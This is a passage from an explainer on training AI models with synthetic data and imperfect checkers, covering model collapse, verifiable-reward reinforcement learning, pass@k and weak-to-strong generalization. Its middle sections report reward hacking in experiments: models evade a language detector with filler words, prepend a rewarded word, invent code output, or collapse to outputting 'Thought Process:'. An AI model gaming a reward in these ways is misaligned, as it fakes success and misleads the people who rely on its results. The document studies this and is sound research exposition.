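Later rounds help only if the checker's errors are independent, so that every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of passing in every round, whatever the mistake. Suppose instead that the checker always passes wrong answers that end in the right digit and always rejects right answers written with a comma. After the first round, the student writes only answers that this checker accepts, so the checker removes nothing in the second round. The share of wrong answers stays at 17% however many rounds developers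 run.

Filtering also can't raise the share of correct answers to a problem that the model never solves. Every answer that gets past the checker is wrong, so the student trains only on wrong answers for that problem.

A filter's precision is the share of the answers it keeps that are right. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports experiments on models that learn programming from their own filtered code. The training method stayed the same and only the filter changed, and the paper attributes the differences in results to the filter's precision.

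### Convergence to the checker's knowledge

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a checker whose errors follow a fixed rule. They use linear regression, in which the modeller estimates the weights that link inputs x to answers y. The checker has its own set of weights, θc, which may be slightly wrong. It accepts an example if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r × (length of x) + σc

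where r sets how lenient the checker is and σc allows for noise. The modeller never sees θc, only whether each example passed. In each round, the current model generates examples, the checker filters them, and the modeller fits a new model to the accepted ones alone.

The proof reduces this to the simpler problem of estimating an average. Suppose the wingspans of individual hoopoes vary with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and someone estimates the average from a few real birds. A computer generates a very large number of wingspans around that estimate, and a checker accepts those within 1 cm of a fixed centre. The average of the accepted figures becomes the new estimate. The table gives the expected squared error, in square centimetres:

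| Centre of the accepted range | Real birds measured | Error at the start | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true average | 25 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.2 cm too high | 25 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 cm too high | 100 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.040 |

Each round moves the estimate about 70% of the way to the checker's centre. This lowers the variance, because estimates that started from different samples of birds end up close together. But if the centre is wrong, it also adds bias. With 25 birds, the starting estimate is so uncertain that the first round helps even with the biased checker, though further rounds undo the gain. With 100 birds, the starting estimate is already better than the checker, so the first round makes it worse.

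Yi and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in the regression model. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the estimated weights and θc is at most

ρ^(2k) × (squared distance at the start) + sampling noise

where ρ is less than 1. The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, so the model converges to θc, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center". A stricter checker gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends up. Only an unbiased checker leads to the truth, and even then one round isn't enough, however many examples it produces.

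The theorem applies only to a checker that stays the same, unlike the judge that Li and colleagues retrained on its own verdicts until it rejected nearly everything. In the simple version, the checker must also reject both wingspans that are too long and wingspans that are too short. If it rejects only those that are too long, the estimate eventually falls below any given value.

Yi and colleagues then tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The checker was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and in each round they kept only the 10% of images of each digit that it rated most realistic. They measured the results by Fréchet inception distance, the usual measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better. The best score was 21.17, compared with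 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the checker, the images degraded severely.

The generator, trained on only 500 images, came close to the result of training on 60,000, but the strongest checker had learned from all 60,000, and some of that information reached the generator through its verdicts. When the checker had learned from fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Even with the best checker, progress levelled off, which the team attributes partly to the lack of variety in the first 500 images and partly to the checker rejecting too many of the digits that were hard to draw.

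They also fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles. They first trained it on 12.5% of a collection of articles with human-written summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the team kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering they fluctuated around the starting level. A biased checker probably doesn't explain the levelling off, because the filter and the test used the same measure. The model wrote only one summary per article, so the filter could only pick the articles it had summarised best, which may have left the model little to learn from.

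A checker that measures errors precisely can still be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a checker that measures every error exactly and accepts answers within a chosen tolerance. The inputs vary at random, whereas Yi and colleagues fix them in advance. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, as in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, tightening the tolerance first lowers the model's error and then raises it, because too few examples pass. A strict checker can also select mostly examples that the model already gets right, which teach it little. Adding some randomness to the generated answers can therefore help.

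### When errors only slow training down

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning. In the method they study, training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. They describe the checker by a single number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = (share of right answers it passes) − (share of wrong answers it passes)

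Suppose half of the model's attempts are right, and a passing answer earns a reward of 1. There are three cases:

- If the checker passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. Right answers earn 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for all attempts, so they become more common.
- If it passes half of each, J is 0. Right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and training has no direction.
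- If it passes 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.1. Right answers now earn less than average, so training makes them rarer.

In their equations, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at a rate proportional to

−J × p² × (1 − p)² ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards)

As long as J is positive, p falls towards zero, though the checker's errors slow the fall. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J at 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. But if p is 1, it doesn't change, so a model that never gets a problem right doesn't improve on it, just as in filtering.

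To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each program against a set of tests and then randomly flipped some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the training problems, the averages over five runs were:

| Right programs passed | Wrong programs passed | J | Problems solved |
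|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at a J of zero, as predicted, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. In the two rows with a J of 0.3, passing wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. The difference would be much larger if these checkers were used to filter training data. If 5% of the answers were right before filtering, the checker that never passes a wrong one would produce a training set of only right answers, while the other would raise the share of right answers only to 7%.

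The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training ended after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up. The team also left out the usual penalty for straying from the original model. With that penalty, their theory predicts that training settles at a level that depends on J, so random errors would lower the final accuracy as well.

Other experiments fit the rule less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. That agrees with the theory, since J was still 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

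Another study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on the same test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, and models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The old test may have been in the model's training data, since the model could complete more than half of the questions when given only the first 60% of each. Whatever the cause, a rising score on an old test is weak evidence that a checker works.

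### Random and systematic errors

Rad and colleagues predict that a faulty checker only slows learning, while Yi and colleagues predict that it limits how good the model can get. Both can be right, because they assume different kinds of errors. Random errors cancel out over many attempts, leaving the difference between how often the checker passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones. But if the checker applies the same slightly wrong rule every time, more training only brings the model closer to that rule.

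*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error in a single set-up. The team trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Software can check these exactly, so the team could add errors to the checker and still measure true accuracy. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result, as Rad and colleagues predict.

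Systematically rejecting right answers also only delayed improvement. In the most extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematically passing wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close, the models soon learned to produce close answers, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed. The checker still passed every right answer, so J had fallen almost to zero, the point where Rad and colleagues predict that learning stalls. Their equations allow J to change during training, but a developer who measured J only at the start would have expected full success.

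A checker can also ruin a model without J ever becoming negative. In another version, the checker passed every right answer and also any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of otherwise normal solutions, and its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model began to write code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an exact checker. Because the checker never rejected a right answer, J could not fall below zero, so the formula predicts a standstill at worst. The formula fails here because it treats all wrong answers alike. Answers with code always earned the reward, while ordinary attempts earned it only when they were correct, so training favoured the code.

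Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends mainly on how often the model already shows the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tends to accompany right answers. Rewarding a common behaviour that accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse, while a rare one usually fades before it matters. The number of errors at the start predicts the outcome poorly. When the team accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, the checker made fewer errors at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught the model to guess too high or too low.

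Using an exact checker in one step out of ten made most of the plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

These were artificial errors in a simple task, but real checkers have similar faults. According to Gupta and Joshi, a program that compares answers with a key rejected 10.4% of right answers on one mathematics test and passed no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.5. Many of a judge's errors are systematic, which can spoil training even when J looks high enough for learning. In one study, the judge accepted the opening of a solution without the solution itself, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

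Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. A checker can also catch a smaller share of mistakes as the generator improves, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. One checker without an answer key caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's.

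Some systematic errors are harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of programming tests that passed some incorrect programs. This inflated the rewards during training, but the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps, and its accuracy on new problems was unaffected. Exact checkers, such as proof checkers, avoid wrong verdicts as long as the formal statement they check matches the intended problem.

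### Confidence as a checker

Fu, Wang and colleagues prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (NeurIPS 2025) that a model can sometimes avoid collapse without an outside checker. They first show that errors grow exponentially in repeated training without enough real data. They then let the model discard some of its outputs based on its own confidence scores, and derive limits on the error that hold for finite samples. Under their conditions, this filter alone prevents collapse, even if all the training data is synthetic.

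The filter uses only confidence, so the guarantee requires the assumption that confidence is related to quality. If confident outputs were no better than the others, the filter would pass good and bad outputs at the same rate, leaving the proportion of good ones unchanged. The guarantee is about stability, so it doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality.

The assumption may not hold in practice. Chen and colleagues describe language models as weak at verifying their own answers, and repeated training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are correct. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its own answers for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident,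 whose answers a confidence filter would keep, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. In a single run that kept only the more confident half of the answers each round, the model became even more overconfident.

This doesn't refute the theorem, since the model's accuracy never collapsed. Sumit and colleagues also found that the rising confidence was avoidable. It came mostly from training on each answer twice, and the rest from top-p sampling. In a run that used each answer once and sampled from the unaltered probabilities, the model's average uncertainty about its own answers stayed level. But training on each answer only once did not clearly improve how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which is what a filter needs.

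## Can outside checks take a model beyond what it could already do?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. The software compares a mathematical answer with an answer key, or runs a program against a set of tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this method the main driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The answer key and the tests come from outside the model, so its own judgement no longer limits the training. But researchers disagree about whether the training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

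### Why training needs a correct attempt

In GRPO, a common form of the method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If one of eight attempts is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the problems that would extend a model's abilities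 the most therefore provide no signal.

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − 0.9999^k

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 0.6% in 64 attempts and 63% in 10,000. A developer who samples 64 attempts each time the problem comes up in training would get a correct solution about once every 157 times.

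Even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. Whether a model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets, so researchers compare models by pass@k at different values of k.

AlphaZero could learn from random moves because even a game between two random players ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Random text, by contrast, almost never solves a mathematics problem. Yue and colleagues suggest that this is why language models have to start from pretraining, and why their attempts stay close to what pretraining taught them.

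### What happens with hundreds of attempts

Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after this kind of reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.1-8B and several others, and tested them on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

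In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved at the first attempt (pass@1) | Solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The team also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a group of about 50 programming problems, another base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

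Lucky guesses could inflate such results. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess, then read the base model's solutions to the hardest remaining problems it had solved. Excluding one unclear case, five of six problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Programming provides stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the pattern there was the same.

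Rad and colleagues, whose equations describe training with a faulty checker, also offer a possible explanation for the loss. In their simplified model, when a problem has several right answers, the one that was most probable at the start eventually crowds out the others. A model that knew three methods may end up using one. It would still solve the problems that method can solve, but it could fail where only a rarer method works.

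The rise from 10% to 28% matters a great deal when the first attempt has to be right. A success somewhere among 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what this training can achieve, but their own figures don't support that in every case. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, they compared six training algorithms after a short run, and all six left pass@256 slightly above the base model's 96.2%.

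### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can do, particularly in subjects where the base model had little training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on many kinds of tasks and used several methods to preserve the variety of its answers. One was a penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model. They updated this copy periodically so that the model could keep changing.

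Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested the ProRL models question by question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. They gave the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 for most questions. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. The second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved.

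Some questions count as gains or losses only by luck, because a model that solves a question once in 5,000 tries may or may not solve it in a given test. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is probably real. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the argument that there is more to gain in less familiar subjects, but 113 of the 175 losses were also outside mathematics.

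The results for individual tasks differ widely:

- **More reliable, same reach.** On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, ProRL was right 96% of the time at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle.
- **Smaller reach.** On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL was ahead by 28% to 4% at the first attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%.
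- **Greater reach.** On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

Longer training enabled the model to solve some problems that its base model had not solved in thousands of attempts, which contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what it could already do. But these problems made up only 2% of those it solved. The base model was also a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned from a much stronger model, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

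More training doesn't always help. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues followed a similar model through 300 training steps. On two of the six tests, it solved more problems within 256 attempts partway through than at the start, but by the end it solved fewer than at the start on five of the six. They also trained one model in two ways on the same mathematics problems. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, it solved at least as many problems as before on all six tests, while after reinforcement learning it solved fewer on four. On the Minerva test, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems at the first attempt (41% against 36%), but the fine-tuned model solved more within 256 attempts (67% against 55%).

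### Reaching problems the model never solves

Even if a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, it can get better at that problem by practicing others, because all problems share the model's parameters. Suppose a problem requires two techniques, and the model finds each one independently 1% of the time, so it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries. If practice on easier problems that need only one of the techniques raises its success with each to 50%, it will solve the hard problem 25% of the time, even if it never solved it during training.

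Partial credit can also give a model something to learn from before it can solve whole problems. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to program in Q, a language for financial databases that looks very different from most others. The model had already read Q code in pretraining, but at the start it solved none of the 136 test problems in five runs, and only 3% of its programs were valid Q. During reinforcement learning, each program earned credit for every test it passed. The training raised the share of valid programs to 89%, but the model solved only 5% of the problems.

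The team then added outside help by collecting 50 correct programs and putting two of them in front of half of the training problems. They steadily reduced that share to zero. This time the model solved 26% of the test problems, again without examples. Showing examples to the untrained model had raised its score only to 0.4%, so it needed both the examples and the practice. Five attempts per problem are too few to tell whether the original model would have found some solutions in thousands of tries.

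Cai and colleagues applied a similar idea to mathematics in June 2026. They had each of five models attempt every training problem 256 times to find the ones it rarely or never solved. A stronger teacher model then wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and they fine-tuned the original model on the solutions before starting reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times, choosing new problems each time.

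Each of the five models attempted 560 problems. Across all five, the base models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. After the training, the models solved 226 of these. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved. Averaged over models and tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

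The gains are far too large compared with the losses to be luck. But a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that its success rate could be as high as about 1.2%, and ProRL's base model had thousands of attempts. The starting scores were also unusually low. In this study, Qwen2.5-7B solved 18% of MATH500 at the first attempt, and 24% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues measured 34% before and 74% after training for the same model, although they trained it on different problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to present answers properly, and the comparison with ordinary training may be too favourable.

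The teacher also supplied information the model didn't have. Cai and colleagues compared only the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning and their full method, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions and how much from the choice of problems. The study shows that a small amount of outside help, 60 to 103 worked solutions per model, can make reinforcement learning much more effective, but not that a checker alone would have achieved this.

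### New mathematics

The strongest evidence against a low ceiling comes from mathematics, where AI models have proved new results. Lance Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 that solve 372 open problems. The manuscripts include a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

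Later that month, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which starts with a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving three variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies all the conditions at once. With n variables there are 2^n possible choices. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, said that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs time of at least

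2^(c × n)

Fortnow sets out the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the time that OpenAI's algorithm needs is at most

2^(constant × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

As n grows, log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below c × n for any positive c, however small. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered, also beats every such bound. Both algorithms can also count the solutions. Each company produced a version of its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two computer scientists posted simpler proofs within days.

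The result has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result is important because researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis. A model that could only repeat the literature would have had no proof to copy, and would have read many papers that assumed the hypothesis.

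In December 2026, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every matrix maps some subspace into itself besides the whole space and the one that contains only zero. The question was whether every bounded linear operator, the counterpart of a matrix in infinite dimensions, does the same for some closed subspace of a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Anthropic's five-page paper, signed by Claude, constructs an operator that does not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

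All these results follow from axioms and previously published mathematics, so they are consistent with the data processing inequality. They show that a model can go beyond what its training text states, but not that it can go beyond what the text implies.

They don't settle the dispute about pass@k. That would require giving the base models the same problems and as many attempts as the finished systems had, which could be an enormous number for proofs this difficult. It is also unclear how far these methods will go. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026), Fortnow admitted that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years. He still expects that P versus NP, which asks whether solutions that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly, will need techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

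### What exact checking contributes

Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates the difference between finding and checking with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group. Similarly, a computer can quickly check a formal proof that may have taken people decades to find.

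A checker's exactness matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in a million attempts, and a checker passes one in every 10,000 wrong proofs. About 100 wrong proofs will pass for every valid one, so only about 1% of the accepted proofs will be valid. This checker easily meets the condition for learning in Rad and colleagues' equations, but it would be nearly useless for finding a new theorem. If the checker never passed a wrong proof, every accepted proof would be valid, however many attempts it took to find one.

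A checker that tests each step also prevents errors from accumulating. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually make at least one mistake in a chain of 100 steps. But if the checker catches each failed step immediately and the model can retry it, the model needs about 101 attempts at single steps, on average, to complete all 100.

Making a proof this precise takes work. *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes formalising a short, well-known proof about algorithms that use random numbers. One step requires n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is a fixed number. With k = 3 this fails for lengths from 2 to 9, so the formal proof has to treat short inputs separately, a step people leave out on paper. Fortnow found it even harder to formalise the claim that a computer can carry out a certain combination of simple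 operations quickly, which was so obvious that he had not mentioned it in his own account of the proof.

Someone also has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, but this requires reading only one statement instead of the whole proof. Szeider made this comparison for OpenAI's refutation and found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

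### When nature is the checker

Many questions have no formal check. In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether its general-purpose GPT-6 models could use reasoning and code to design new proteins that bind to chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, according to *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). The designs showed evidence of binding for all five targets in laboratory tests. *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026) reports that about 11% of the designs bound.

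Only laboratory tests could show which designs were in the 11%. The team could have left out the other 89% if the models could have predicted this. An exact calculation from the laws of physics would take far too much computing power.

This was a test of finished designs, and OpenAI did not train the models on the results. It therefore shows what the models could already do with specialised tools, but not how much they could learn from laboratory results.

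Such results would be informative, because at a success rate of 11% each verdict carries up to half a bit of information, compared with about 0.08 bits when 1% of attempts pass. But it would be hard to get enough of them. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, each of the 450 training steps used 128 problems with eight attempts each, for a total of about 460,000 verdicts from software. A laboratory that tested 1,000 designs a week would need almost nine years to provide as many. Developers could probably manage with far fewer by choosing the most informative designs to test, but every round of training would still have to wait for the laboratory's results.

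A faster option is to train a second model to predict the laboratory's test results and use it as the checker. Its predictions cost almost nothing, but they contain systematic errors, especially for designs unlike those in its training data, so only new measurements would show how many of the accepted designs work.

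## Can a student outdo the model that wrote its training data?

Even without a checker, a student can sometimes outdo its generator. The generator's errors may cancel out, the student may already have learned things the generator hasn't, or the generator may work from documents that contain information missing from its weights. If none of these applies, the student ends up with the generator's gaps, often filled with confident false statements.

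### Averaging out errors

Suppose three teachers answer the same true-or-false questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The first term covers the cases where all three are right, and the second covers those where exactly two are. A student that gives the majority's answer is therefore right 78% of the time, more often than any of its teachers. With eleven such teachers, it would be right 92% of the time. The gain disappears if all the teachers get the same questions wrong, because the majority is then right only 70% of the time, however many teachers there are.

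A student can give its teachers' majority answer without counting votes. If two of the three teachers answer "true", a student that imitates all of them learns to answer "true" with a probability of two-thirds. If it samples from these probabilities, it is only as good as the average teacher. At a low temperature, however, it almost always gives the most likely answer, which is the majority's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, in a simplified setting, a student can't beat its best teacher by plain imitation but sometimes can at a low temperature.

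A student can learn the right answer even when most of its teachers get it wrong. Suppose only one chess teacher in five knows the best move in a position, and the other four choose at random among all 20 legal moves. Together they play the best move 24% of the time and each other move 4% of the time, so a student that always plays their most common move will play the best one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three small transformers on written records of the moves and results, without giving them the rules, the board or the players' ratings. The models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a level of roughly 1450 to 1500. A player should score about 93% against an opponent rated 450 points lower, so the first model was far better than anyone it had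 learned from. Most of its advantage came from a few positions, where a low temperature kept it from blundering.

The third model did not play better than the players it was trained on. The team argues that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true between 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, the stronger players' moves varied less in the positions the team could compare. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. AlphaZero went much further, but it could use the rules of chess to score its games.

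Averaging probably helps language models less than it helps a crowd of chess players, because the models tend to make the same mistakes, like the judges in Gupta and Joshi's review. Sampling at a low temperature also removes rare cases, as well as blunders.

### Knowledge the student already has

A student model that is more capable than its teacher may need only a rough indication of the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large pretrained language models on labels produced by smaller ones. The larger models outperformed the smaller ones. The OpenAI team intended the experiment as an analogy for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

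When a student outdoes the model that wrote its training data, the likely reason is elicitation: training draws out knowledge the student already had. Suppose a beginner in Portuguese labels sentences as grammatical or not and gets a fifth of them wrong. A model that already knows Portuguese well can learn from the labels that the task is about grammar, then apply its own knowledge, which is better than the beginner's. A model that knows no Portuguese could learn only from the labels, including the mistakes.

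Later theory specifies when this works. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. In the simplest version, which uses squared error,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

This version assumes that the student can represent the true rule, that it can represent any blend of two rules it can represent separately, and that it learns the rule closest to the teacher's answers. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

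For example, suppose the right answers lie on a straight line, the teacher's answers scatter around it, and the student can learn only straight lines. The student can't reproduce the scatter, so it avoids much of the teacher's error. But if the teacher's answers lie on a line that is too steep, the student copies that line exactly, so it gives the same wrong answers and doesn't improve on the teacher.

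Longer training can therefore do harm, because a flexible student eventually learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. The 2025 paper warns against this overfitting, and in its bounds the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher still has to be reasonably accurate, and its confidence has to be a fairly reliable sign of whether it is right. This mechanism also can't supply facts that neither model has.

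### Rewriting source documents

Documents can supply such facts, and a generator can make them easier to learn. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with a library of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model directly on the library made it worse at answering questions about the texts. They then had GPT-4 pick out the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how they were related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the library.

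The team tested the models on 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%:

| Model | Without the texts | With the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on GPT-4's rewriting | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

In the last column, the Llama models received passages found by a search program, while GPT-4 received the whole relevant text. Without the texts, the small student beat GPT-4, which had written its training data. But GPT-4 had access to the texts when it wrote that data, and with them it did far better than the student. Training on the rewritten library gave Llama 80% of the improvement it got from the retrieved passages.

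Simple paraphrasing worked much less well. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiments, attributes this to the lack of variety in paraphrases. Connecting the items in a text produces more varied material and states relationships that the text only implies. If one page says that a man works at a mill and another says that the Harper family owns the mill, a model trained on both may not learn that he works for the Harpers, but it is more likely to learn this from a sentence that says so.

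Yang and colleagues conclude that the rewriting rearranges knowledge and does not create any. Their simplified mathematical model shows where such rearranging has to stop. Each item in the library has stated relationships to λ others on average, and the generator writes out any relationship that follows from a chain of stated ones. In a large library, the share of all pairs that the student can eventually learn is

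(1 − ρ)²

where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)), which is the chance that a chain of relationships starting at a random item soon runs out. With 1,000 items and λ = 2, the library states only 0.2% of the possible relationships, and rewriting can raise the student's share to about 63%. The other relationships don't follow from anything in the library, so more rewriting will never supply them.

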